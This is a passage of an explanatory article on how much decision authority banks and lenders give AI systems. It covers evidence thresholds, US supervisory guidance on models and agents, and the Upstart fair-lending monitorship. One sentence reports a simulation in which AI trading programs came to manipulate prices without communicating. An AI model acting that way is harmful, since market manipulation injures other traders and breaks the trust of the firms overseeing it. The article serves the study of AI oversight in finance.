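# Evidence for Giving AI More Decision Authority in Finance: Fairness, Audit Records, Observation Periods and Economic Stability

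## What it means to give an AI system more authority over financial decisions

Banks, lenders and trading firms use artificial intelligence (AI) to read documents, score loan applicants, flag suspicious payments and propose trades. In most of these uses, a person still makes the decision. A firm extends a system's *decision authority* when it lets the system decide or do more without a person approving it first. For example, a lender might stop reviewing the small loans that its model approves, or a payments company might let software release transfers that a clerk used to release. A firm that removes human reviewers needs grounds to expect acceptable results without them, even though review takes time and money and reviewers who almost always agree with the system seem to add little. No regulator or bank supervisor has published a single set of numerical thresholds for this step, so each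 firm has to work out how much evidence is enough.

### Four levels of authority

Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, sorts the authority of AI systems in finance into four levels: assist, recommend, act with approval, and act autonomously. Other schemes divide authority differently. The Agent Reliability Profiles proposal, for example, uses five tiers, T0 to T4. Han writes about *agents*, AI systems that take actions through tools, such as sending a payment or closing a case, but Han's levels also apply to an ordinary credit-scoring model. The table adapts Han's examples for lending and for settlement, the step in which one party pays another.

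| Authority level | Loan application | Settlement between two companies |
|---|---|---|
| Assist | Retrieves credit data and summarises the file | Matches the two sides' records |
| Recommend | Recommends terms | Proposes an amount |
| Act with approval | Issues terms that a person has approved | Submits a settlement that a person has approved |
| Act autonomously | Approves, refuses or prices the loan | Negotiates and settles |

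Suppose two companies disagree about what one owes the other. An assisting system compares both sets of records and marks the differences. A recommending system also proposes an amount, and a clerk decides whether to pay it. A system with authority to act on approval also submits the payment once the clerk agrees. An autonomous system negotiates the amount with the other company's agent and pays it, and the clerk learns of the payment afterwards from the records.

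The firm needs more evidence at each level down the table, even though the software may be the same. Han gives the example of a credit agent. When the agent only summarises an applicant's file, an underwriter reads the summary and decides whether to approve the loan. Once the agent is allowed to refuse the loan, the lender has to explain and defend a refusal that no employee made.

Removing human review can increase the harm from an agent's mistakes even if its error rate stays the same. In a hypothetical case, the agent misreads 2% of files badly enough to change the decision, and underwriters catch 90% of these mistakes. On 4,000 applications a month, the agent misreads 80 files and 8 applicants get the wrong decision. Without the underwriters, 80 applicants would get the wrong decision, ten times as many. The agent's error rate would have to fall to about 0.2% to keep wrong decisions at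 8 a month without review.

Wrongful refusals are also harder for lenders to detect than wrongful approvals. If a lender approves a loan it should have refused, it may find out when the borrower defaults. But an applicant it wrongly refuses never gets the chance to repay, so the loan book doesn't show the error.

How easily a firm can undo an action also matters. Sisodia (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, contrasts a memo, which somebody can check before using it, with a market order, which takes effect once the system submits it. In Sisodia's "decision delegation matrix", the system's authority depends on how serious and reversible a mistake would be and how strong the independent checks are. People keep the decision when a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse and checks are weak. When checks on an equally serious decision are strong,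 the system can recommend or prepare the action, but a person still signs off. The system acts automatically only when the action is small and reversible and checks are strong. Sisodia offers the matrix as a synthesis of the literature, not as a regulatory standard. It fits small personal loans awkwardly, because the sum is trivial to the bank but a refusal may be serious for an applicant who has nowhere else to borrow.

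Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it might appear from the table. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, match the form of oversight to the risk of the decision, and bank loan approval is one of their examples. They also cite Green's argument, about governments' use of algorithms, that people cannot perform the oversight that policies expect of them. A lender should therefore measure the "nine in ten" figure above rather than assume it. If its underwriters approve nearly everything without reading it, the lender has already given the AI authority over those decisions without meaning to.

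### How much authority firms delegate now

The newest figures come from the fourth survey of AI by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms: *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The two regulators published it on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire with its detailed questions about agents. Of those 105:

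- 80% used agents for decision support
- 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules
- 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions
- 2% had agents with broad autonomy, able to start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time.

The categories overlap, since one firm may run several agents. Two per cent of 105 is about two firms, too few to support much of a conclusion. The 46% is arguably more important, because an agent that acts within predefined rules does so without a person approving each action. That is decision authority, however narrow the rules, and the percentages do not measure how narrow they are.

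Firms are more cautious about using agents to move money or decide customers' cases. No more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, including deployments planned for the coming year, compared with 34% for automated messages to customers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's account of a Financial Times report.

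An older figure of 2% is still cited. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that 2% of AI uses were fully autonomous and 55% involved some automated decision-making. The 2026 figures count firms instead of uses, so the matching percentages do not show that delegation stayed the same for two years.

Surveys that define autonomy differently produce very different results. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* covered 352 financial firms worldwide. Of its industry respondents, 52% were adopting agentic AI (23% at a mature stage and 29% in pilots), and 55% named loss of human oversight as a risk. In June 2026, CIO Dive reported a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, which found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave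 the agents autonomy. That is about 58% of all firms surveyed, compared with the British regulators' figure of 2%. The samples differ, but such a wide gap probably comes mostly from what each survey counted as autonomy. A percentage of "autonomous" firms therefore means little without a description of which actions the agents may take.

DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms in the full British survey had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and around half reported periodic reviews of their systems. A firm that doesn't monitor its AI systems has little evidence for deciding whether to give them more authority.

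### A lender considering the step

A hypothetical lender receives 4,000 personal loan applications each month. Of the applicants, 15% (600) belong to a protected group, meaning one covered by discrimination law. The other 3,400 form the comparison group, and the lender approves half of them. Of the loans it makes, 5% default within 12 months. If it approved the protected group at the same rate, it would make 2,000 loans a month, and about 100 of those would default within 12 months.

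A person reviews every decision at present. The lender is considering letting its system refuse and approve small loans without review.

A lender that let an AI system decide loan applications would be granting it two separate powers, to approve and to refuse. Bad approvals lose the lender money and usually come to light, but the harm from a bad refusal falls on the applicant and stays hidden. The lender could sensibly let the system approve loans and keep human reviewers for refusals, or require different evidence before granting each power.

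### What an evidence threshold consists of

An *evidence threshold* consists of a measure, a required value, and the sample or period over which the value must hold before the firm extends the system's authority. In practice, the firm also needs to specify the claim that the measure is supposed to support and what it will do if the system misses the value. The lender's threshold for refusals might look like this:

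| Part | The lender's threshold for refusals |
|---|---|
| Claim | The system rarely refuses a small loan that the lender's own policy would allow |
| Measure | Share of the system's refusals that an underwriter, working without sight of the system's answer, would reverse |
| Required value | At most 1%, with 95% confidence |
| Sample | 300 refusals, picked at random, from one version of the system |
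| On failure | Reviewers stay, the lender finds and repairs the cause, and testing starts again on new cases |

The lender should write all this down before it sees any results. Otherwise it is liable to adjust the required value to match what the system achieved, or to debate whether the value was too strict if the system misses it. The measure is also limited because an underwriter can spot a refusal that departs from policy but cannot know whether the applicant would have repaid.

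With any threshold, a firm may give authority to a bad system that was lucky in the test or withhold it from a good system that was unlucky. Much of the harm from the first error falls on applicants. After the second, the lender keeps paying for unnecessary reviews and customers wait longer for an answer. For a given sample size, a stricter threshold makes the first error less likely and the second more likely. Only more evidence reduces the chance of both, and how to weigh them against each other is a matter of judgement.

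### What 300 clean cases support

The figure of 300 comes from a short calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the system fails on any one case, and suppose the cases are independent, so that a failure on one makes a failure on another neither more nor less likely. The probability of getting through *n* cases without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

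(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. Hence *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

When a system has handled a number of cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 divided by that number, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 such cases, a lender can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1% (the exact bound is 0.99%), but not that the system never fails.

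Tighter bounds on the failure rate require many more cases. A bound of 0.2%, which would have made up for the missing underwriters, takes 1,500 cases without a failure. A bound of 0.1% takes 3,000, and 0.01% takes 30,000. A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and two failures raise it to about 6.3, which increases the number of cases needed in proportion.

We can use the same arithmetic to calculate the two errors and compare a test of 300 cases that allows no failures with a test of 630 cases that allows up to two.

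| True failure rate | Chance of passing: 300 cases, no failures | Chance of passing: 630 cases, at most two failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 97% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.03% |

Both tests reject a system with a 1% failure rate 95 times in 100. The shorter test also rejects about a quarter of systems that fail only once in a thousand cases. The longer test rejects about 3% of them, but it requires the lender to do 330 more reviews.

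Retesting undermines the protection unless the lender accounts for the repeated attempts. If the lender can draw another 300 cases after each failed test without repairing the system, a system with a 1% failure rate has a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, and it will almost certainly pass given enough attempts.

### When the cases are not independent

In lending, many errors share a cause. If a credit bureau's data feed loses a field, the system may misjudge every application until somebody notices. Suppose the 300 cases came from 30 days, ten from each, and the system got each day's cases either all right or all wrong. The lender then has 30 independent trials rather than 300, and the upper bound is 10%.

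The dependence is usually partial. A common correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases in each batch and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same batch. With batches of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 cases count as about 55 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 5.5%. A sample with no failures can't be used to estimate ρ, because it can't show whether failures cluster. The lender has to judge ρ from past incidents, and it can reduce the effect of correlation by spreading its sample over many days and data sources.

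The calculation also assumes that the lender tested the system it is going to use. Han notes that the companies supplying the underlying models update them on their own schedules, even when the bank changes nothing. In Han's credit experiment, a routine model refresh moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to carry it across the approval threshold. After such an update, the 300 clean cases came from an earlier version of the system. 凤凰网 reports that in the 2026 British survey, third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms had a deep understanding of those third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on the vendor's assurances.

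People and other programs also react to the system. Fraudsters may start looking for what an unreviewed system lets through, which they had less reason to do while underwriters read every file. 凤凰网 describes a simulation by Wharton School researchers in which AI trading programs could end up manipulating prices without communicating, just by responding to each other's moves. A firm that tested one such program alone would not have seen this, however many trials it ran.

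### Four kinds of evidence

The lender needs more than a sound estimate of the error rate before it removes its reviewers. *Fairness* evidence helps show how errors and refusals are distributed between groups. An error rate of 1% across all applicants could mean nearly 7% in the protected group and none elsewhere. *Audit completeness* is the share of decisions whose inputs, system version, reasons, approvals and effects the lender can reconstruct from its records when an applicant complains or an examiner asks. The *observation period* is how long the lender monitors the system at one authority level before considering the next. Because the lender counts defaults over 12 months, a few weeks without problems cannot show whether the approvals were sound. Evidence of *economic stability* helps show whether the results would hold in a different economic regime, meaning a period in which interest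 rates, employment, prices and policy keep roughly the same relation to outcomes. Even 24,000 loans from one calm year provide evidence about only one regime.

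## What American bank supervisors ask for in 2026

Three federal agencies supervise American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervise most others. For about fifteen years, their guidance on models came mainly from one document. In April 2026 the agencies replaced it with looser guidance that does not cover AI agents. In November the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework that mostly covers agents and generative AI.

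### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7, in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. It relied on *validation*, meaning testing by people independent of the model's developers. An unsigned guide at stateofai.pages.dev lists three parts of validation, which a lender might apply as follows:

- **Conceptual soundness:** do the model's design and data suit its use? A model built on homeowners' repayment records may forecast badly for tenants.
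- **Ongoing monitoring:** does the model still work as applicants, products and markets change?
- **Outcomes analysis:** did the forecasts match what happened? *Backtesting*, which compares past forecasts with later events, is one form of this.

Banks conventionally reviewed their models once a year. SR 11-7 set no numerical thresholds, so each bank had to decide how large a gap between forecast and outcome was cause for concern.

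The choice makes a large difference. The lender in the earlier example expects 5% of a month's 2,000 loans, or about 100, to default, but chance alone will often move the count by ten or so. If defaults are independent of each other, two possible triggers for an investigation compare like this:

| Defaults that trigger an investigation | Chance of a false alarm, if the true rate is still 5% | Chance of noticing that the true rate has risen to 6% |
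|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 2.5% | 51% |
| 130 or more | 0.2% | 18% |

With monthly checks, the lower trigger would produce at least one false alarm in about a quarter of years. The higher trigger would miss the rise in most months. Defaults also tend to rise and fall together with the economy, so false alarms are more common than the table shows.

### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. All three agencies issued the same text, which the OCC published as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the three parts of validation and "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with the knowledge, independence and standing to get a model changed. Banks should still validate models they buy, even if the vendor withholds the code.

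According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the agencies also stopped expecting an annual review and removed their explicit expectations about the board's role. The OCC withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models, including an appendix on safety and compliance. How often a model is validated now depends on the model, how often it changes and what data the bank has. Under the Agent Reliability Profiles proposal, by contrast, an agent's authority would expire.

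The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that uses many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. If the lender in the example made 2,000 loans a month of $10,000 each, it would lend $240 million a year, so its assets would probably be far below $30 billion. Its wrongful refusals would still harm applicants as much as a larger bank's would.

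The guidance is not binding, even for large banks. Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but the Federal Reserve says supervisors may act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor management of model risk.

Under the guidance, when a bank extends a model beyond its original application, sound practice involves considering further analysis of the new use and its limits, and reviewing the existing controls. The better reading is that a lender should look again at both the model and its controls before it removes a human underwriter. It is debatable whether the removal counts as an extension, because the lender could argue that the model still scores personal loans, as it did before. But the guidance also ties the rigour of oversight to a model's *materiality*, which depends on its purpose and on how much its output matters to business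 decisions, and a score matters more when no underwriter can overrule it.

### Agents fall outside the April guidance

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. The agencies excluded simple arithmetic and fixed rules that don't rely on such theory. They also excluded generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, because they consider both new and quickly changing.

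Whether the guidance applies therefore depends on how the lender decides to refuse the applicant. The guidance covers a statistical credit score, because that is a model. It probably doesn't cover a fixed rule that refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income, and it explicitly excludes an agent built on a language model. If the agent consults a credit score before it refuses, the guidance applies to the score but not to how the agent uses it.

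The Federal Reserve leaves banks to work out controls for the excluded systems from their own risk management and governance practices. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises this for excluding the systems without putting anything in place of the guidance. Examiners will still ask a bank how it tests and monitors its agents and who challenges the results, so the bank needs answers even if the agencies haven't described good ones. The commentary also points out that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit, but these controls were not designed to challenge what the companies were doing. A bank could repeat this mistake with agents if it sets up a review committee that never sees a failed test.

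### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC filled part of this gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*. "Super intelligence" is the current administration's name for all artificial intelligence, and the OCC uses it for ordinary systems as well as advanced ones. The framework has sixteen components grouped into six pillars, and two of the components appear under more than one pillar.

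| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | How the bank prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human control, whether in the loop or on the loop; cybersecurity; compliance; privacy and data governance; model risk management |
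| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Human control, as above; governance and accountability; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from failures | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence there is that the controls keep working | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

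The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. A bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank has given the system, and the degree of human oversight. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

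This is a better basis for decisions about authority than the April guidance, which separates systems by technology. The lender's software might not change when it removes the underwriters, but the software has more agency and less human oversight, and both changes point towards a higher tier. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists other factors that a bank may weigh, including whether it can reverse a decision, how the decision affects customers and how well the bank can explain it. Autonomous refusals would score badly on several of these, even for small loans.

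The two kinds of human control correspond roughly to the top two authority levels. With a human *in the loop*, a person reviews and approves each action before it happens. A human *on the loop* monitors the system and has both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. A supervisor who reads a summary the next morning lacks that practical ability if the lender's system emails refusals within seconds. Holding each refusal for a day would give the supervisor a chance to stop it, but applicants would wait longer for an answer.

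### What can serve as evidence

The framework's *testing* component has no single standard for all systems. According to Morrison Foerster, the range, rigour, frequency and independence of tests may depend on how material the use is. A bank may also adapt its validation to how fast the system changes, whether it relies on a vendor's continuously updated model, and whether it is non-deterministic (the same input can produce different outputs). The lender could check for non-determinism by submitting each test application ten times. If the system approves an applicant on seven runs and refuses on three, a correct answer from a single run would be partly due to luck.

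*Documentation* starts before deployment, when a bank may record what the system is for, what it must not do, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person has to review or suspend it. The bank may then extend its data governance to the system's prompts, outputs and logs. With both sets of records, an examiner can compare what an agent did with what the bank had allowed it to do. The OCC places documentation and auditability in the assurance pillar, alongside testing, so records are part of the evidence that controls work.

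*Independent challenge* belongs to the same pillar. SR 26-2 does not cover agents, but its division of labour is useful here. Validators test the model, and internal audit generally checks whether their work was rigorous instead of repeating it. If the lender applied this to its test of 300 refusals, an auditor would check that the sample was random and that the underwriters worked without seeing the system's answers.

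*Performance monitoring* covers both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm, but rare events take far more data to detect. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 cases, such as refusing an applicant because it has read another person's file. A test of 300 cases has a 3% chance of including at least one such mistake. A month of 4,000 applications has a 33% chance, and a full year has a 99% chance. An agent could therefore pass its test and run for several months before the lender saw the problem. For rare events, limits on what the agent can do may be more useful than a longer test.

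The bank also needs to be able to stop the system. For more consequential or autonomous uses, it may document and test how it would suspend an agent and continue the work by other means. If the system became faulty, a lender that had dismissed its underwriters would have to keep using it or stop lending.

### The numbers a bank has to choose

SR 26-2 contains no minimum accuracy, sample size or observation period. The Federal Reserve refers instead to the bank's own "established performance thresholds". Morrison Foerster says that under the November framework, a bank may calibrate its metrics and thresholds to the system's potential consequences, autonomy, expected variability and rate of change. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework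 and that nothing in it is an enforceable standard. Any figure in such a document could therefore guide examiners without becoming a requirement for banks.

The table sets the two documents against the parts of an evidence threshold.

| Part of the threshold | April guidance (models) | November framework (mainly agents) | Left to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | A clear statement of the model's purpose | Documented purpose and permitted actions | What must be true before review ends |
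| Measure | Comparison of outputs with real outcomes | Average performance and rare, harmful events | Which mistakes count, and how to weigh them |
| Required value | The bank's own thresholds | Thresholds calibrated to the use | The number and the confidence level |
| Sample or period | Depends on the model, its changes and the data | Depends on materiality and rate of change | How many cases, over how many months |
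| On failure | Adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model | Contain, suspend, recover and escalate | What triggers each step, and who decides |

Two banks could follow the same advice and both describe their testing as proportionate, yet have very different evidence. If one found no mistakes in 100 refusals and the other found none in 3,000, the rule of three would give upper bounds on their error rates of about 3% and 0.1%. At 4,000 decisions a month, the first bank could be making up to about 120 mistakes a month and the second up to about 4.

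### What examiners can do about weak evidence

Tolomia (2026), in a Quartz article that draws on a Reuters report, wrote that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI in every routine examination and press banks on its use in lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. The agencies had not mandated particular practices at the time and treated the discussions mainly as fact-finding.

The OCC and the FDIC have limited what examiners can do with the answers. Under a 2026 rule, examiners may issue a *matter requiring attention*, their main formal criticism, only for an actual violation of banking law or regulation, or for imprudent conduct that has caused or could cause material financial harm (Jones Day, *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency*, 2026). The OCC (2026) intends to use its discretion to criticize violations only when they are substantive. For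 lesser weaknesses, examiners can make a "supervisory observation". The bank need not act on an observation or show it to its board, and examiners may not formally track whether anything changes (Arnold & Porter, *OCC and FDIC Overhaul Bank Supervision, MRAs and Enforcement Framework*, 2026).

This matters most for wrongful refusals. Suppose a bank's agent wrongly refuses 80 creditworthy applicants a month and the bank loses $300 of profit on each. The $24,000 monthly loss is trivial to almost any bank, but 80 people a month go without loans they should have had. Unless the refusals break a law, an examiner may have grounds only for an observation. If the same agent approved bad loans, the bank would lose more and examiners could criticise it more easily. A bank that sets its thresholds by what examiners can formally criticise will therefore tend to test approvals more carefully than refusals.

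Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap the limits on bank examiners because they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI. Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, had urged the agencies to rescind the rule when it was still a proposal.

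### The dispute over discretion

Supporters of discretion point first to the pace of change in AI. On 1 May 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, cited Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign of how fast AI can advance and argued that supervision has to keep up, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Prepares New Playbook to Support Bank AI Adoption*. The OCC plans to update its framework regularly, and it can revise advice to examiners faster than it can revise a binding rule. The OCC (2026) also described the April guidance as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and focus examinations on larger risks.

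The variety of uses is a stronger reason to avoid a universal number. A 1% error rate might be fine for an agent that drafts internal memos but disastrous for one that releases ten-million-dollar payments, so a single figure would be wrong for at least one of them. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, adds that examiners already have some tools to make sure these systems operate safely, even though the recent guidance did not set rules.

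Discretion lets a bank judge its own evidence even when it stands to save money by removing reviewers. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that regulators consider definitive guidance impractical while the technology is changing so quickly, and argues that banks must face the risks anyway. That is sound advice, but it does little to restrain a careless bank, especially if examiners can only make observations.

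According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), Better Markets argued that the OCC's November framework leaves out the risk of a model rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, and lets banks decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending. Evan LeFlore, the group's director of AI, innovation and economic opportunity, gave the OCC some credit for addressing AI at all. The framework partly answers the criticism. Morrison Foerster's summary includes explainability among the risk factors and notes that AI can make an outcome harder to explain. Banks must also still comply with fair-lending law, including Regulation B as amended in 2026. But LeFlore's objection still partly holds, because listing explainability as something a bank may consider is much weaker than requiring an explanation.

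The other two criticisms came from Phillip Basil, the group's director of economic growth and financial stability. He objected that the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. Under the governance component, they *may* set a risk appetite, name accountable executives and receive reports, but these options don't make them responsible for the result, so Basil has a point. He also found the OCC inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. The OCC tells examiners not to treat it as one and doesn't require banks to define a separate appetite for AI risk, yet the governance component allows for one. These positions don't contradict each other, but they leave a bank unsure whether to put a specific limit on what its agents may do.

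Better Markets' own proposals suggest a middle course. In a report published a week earlier, the group called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models. Neither proposal would require regulators to choose an error rate. Supervisors could go further by requiring each bank to write down its thresholds before testing and to show examiners the results, including failed attempts. Banks could then keep different thresholds for different uses, and examiners could see when a bank had lowered its standard to fit its system. This would add paperwork, which the agencies have been trying to reduce.

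The agencies may still take up such ideas. In April the OCC announced that the agencies planned a joint request for information on model risk, covering banks' use of AI and agents in particular. The request would collect comments without setting a standard, so banks would still have to choose their own thresholds in the meantime.

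## Testing a lending model for fairness: the Upstart monitorship

Better Markets has called for independent audits of lending models, and one such audit is public. Between 2021 and 2024 a law firm tested the model of Upstart, an American company whose AI system decides who gets a personal loan from its partner banks and at what interest rate. The firm found lower approval rates for Black applicants and identified another model that would probably have narrowed the gap. But the firm and Upstart could not agree on how much loss of accuracy is acceptable in a fairer model.

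### How the monitorship began

Upstart's model uses education data as well as credit records. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center reported that graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges were paying more for loans than similar applicants from other colleges. Upstart disputed this. In December 2020 the company, the Center and a civil rights organisation, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor. The agreement was to run for two years from the monitor's first report (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020), but the work lasted until March 2024.

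In a 2020 letter, the CFPB, the federal regulator of consumer finance, had already required Upstart to run its own tests for adverse impact and accuracy by group, and to research less discriminatory models. The monitorship added an outside tester and public results.

Relman Colfax published an initial report in April 2021 and set out most of its method that November in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021). Two more reports followed under the same title.

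Before testing began, Upstart changed its model to group colleges by their graduates' incomes instead of their students' average entrance-test scores. It also adjusted the incomes so that colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group ranked the same, on average, as other colleges. The monitor tested only the changed model, so nobody outside Upstart knows whether these changes helped.

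The model predicts the chance that an applicant will default or repay early, turns that prediction into an interest rate, and refuses the applicant if the rate is higher than any eligible bank allows. The monitor left out applicants who did not meet any bank's minimum requirements, so the results mostly reflect the model rather than the banks' rules.

### Inferring race from name and address

American lenders outside the mortgage market usually don't know an applicant's race. Upstart estimated it with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines surnames with addresses. Suppose 30% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 70% are white, and a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant is Black are then 0.9 (0.3 × 3) to 0.7, which is a probability of about 56%.

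The monitor divided each person among the groups by probability rather than assigning them to the most likely one. It would have counted this applicant as 0.56 of a Black applicant and 0.44 of a white one. It estimated sex from first names and took age from dates of birth. It did not test results for Native American or multiracial applicants because the estimates for them are too unreliable.

Estimates like these can hide a gap in approval rates. Suppose two applicants are each given a 50% chance of being Black, and the lender refuses the one who is Black and approves the one who is white. The method counts each applicant as half Black and half white, so both groups appear to have a 50% approval rate. A lender that relies on inferred race should therefore leave some margin above its threshold.

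### Approval-rate ratios and price gaps

The *approval-rate ratio* is the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. Relman Colfax, the monitor, treated a ratio below 0.90 as large enough to matter if the gap was also statistically significant, meaning more than two standard deviations from zero. American employment regulators use a looser rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, with a threshold of 0.80. Relman Colfax chose the stricter figure partly because a lender can rebuild and retest an automated model more easily than an employer can redesign a hiring test.

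For interest rates, the monitor divided the difference between two groups' average rates by the standard deviation of rates across all applicants. It counted a result above 0.30 as large. This limit is fairly generous. If the standard deviation were 6 percentage points, the groups' average rates could differ by 1.8 points, or up to $180 a year on a $10,000 loan, before the monitor counted the difference as large.

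A lender needs to measure disparities in both approvals and interest rates, because the maximum rate it sets can shift a disparity from one to the other. A bank with a low maximum refuses many applicants whom the model scores as risky, so the gap appears in approvals. If the bank raises its maximum, it accepts more of these applicants but charges them more, so more of the gap appears in interest rates.

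The monitor did not adjust for credit scores or other accepted measures of risk, because doing so would assume that the lender had no better way to measure risk, which the monitor was trying to test. The unadjusted gap is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of a violation. ACPR (2026), the French supervisor of banks and insurers, similarly distinguishes between disparity, bias and discrimination, and treats a disparity as discrimination only after a judgement about norms and context.

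In the first quarter of 2021, only Black applicants had an approval-rate ratio below the 0.90 threshold. Women were also approved less often than men, but their ratio was above the threshold, and no price gap exceeded 0.30. The ratio for Black applicants was again below 0.90 in the third quarter of 2021 and the first quarter of 2022. The public reports omit the exact ratios, so readers cannot tell how far below 0.90 they were. Upstart called the disparity "an industry-wide challenge", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

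### The proxy test

A lender can leave race out of its model and still use a *proxy*, a variable that helps prediction solely or largely because it is correlated with race. To look for proxies, the monitor tried to predict borrowers' protected characteristics from Upstart's variables and compared the results with guesses based only on the size of each group. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a model finds more members of a group and mislabels fewer other people as members.

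| Characteristic | Guessing from group sizes | Best model using all of Upstart's variables |
|---|---|---|
| Race or national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 |
| Aged 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 |

The monitor judged the gains for race and sex too small to matter, but not the gains for age. This is unsurprising, since many credit variables measure how long someone has done something. The monitor therefore retrained the model separately on younger and older borrowers, with and without the suspect variables. The variables still improved predictions within each age group, so they were useful for more than indicating age.

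The test can miss proxies formed by combinations of variables. Two variables that each predict race poorly may predict it well together, and a machine-learning model creates such combinations by itself. The monitor found no evidence of proxies, but it could not rule them out because it could not inspect these combinations.

### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

A *less discriminatory alternative* is a model that serves the lender's purpose about as well as the current one but has a smaller gap between groups. The monitor searched for one by retraining Upstart's model with different combinations of variables removed and different training settings. It then measured each version's accuracy and the gaps between groups.

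It would recommend only versions that passed ordinary validation, created no large new gap for another group, did not significantly worsen any existing large gap, and were not much less accurate for any group. A minimum size for gaps keeps a trivial loss from ruling out a large improvement. In the monitor's hypothetical example, a new model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 and lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. If every decline counted, the lender would have to reject that model.

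The hardest condition was that the alternative should not perform meaningfully worse than the existing model. Upstart measures performance with a confidential error score, where lower is better. It splits its loan records into equal parts, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until it has tested on every part. The scores vary from part to part. Relman Colfax (2022) calculated from five parts that the average score had a standard error of 10 points, so a repeat on similar data would land within 10 points of the average about 68% of the time. It proposed accepting any fairer model whose average error fell within that range.

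Two of the many candidates stood out:

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval-rate ratios | Higher for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group |
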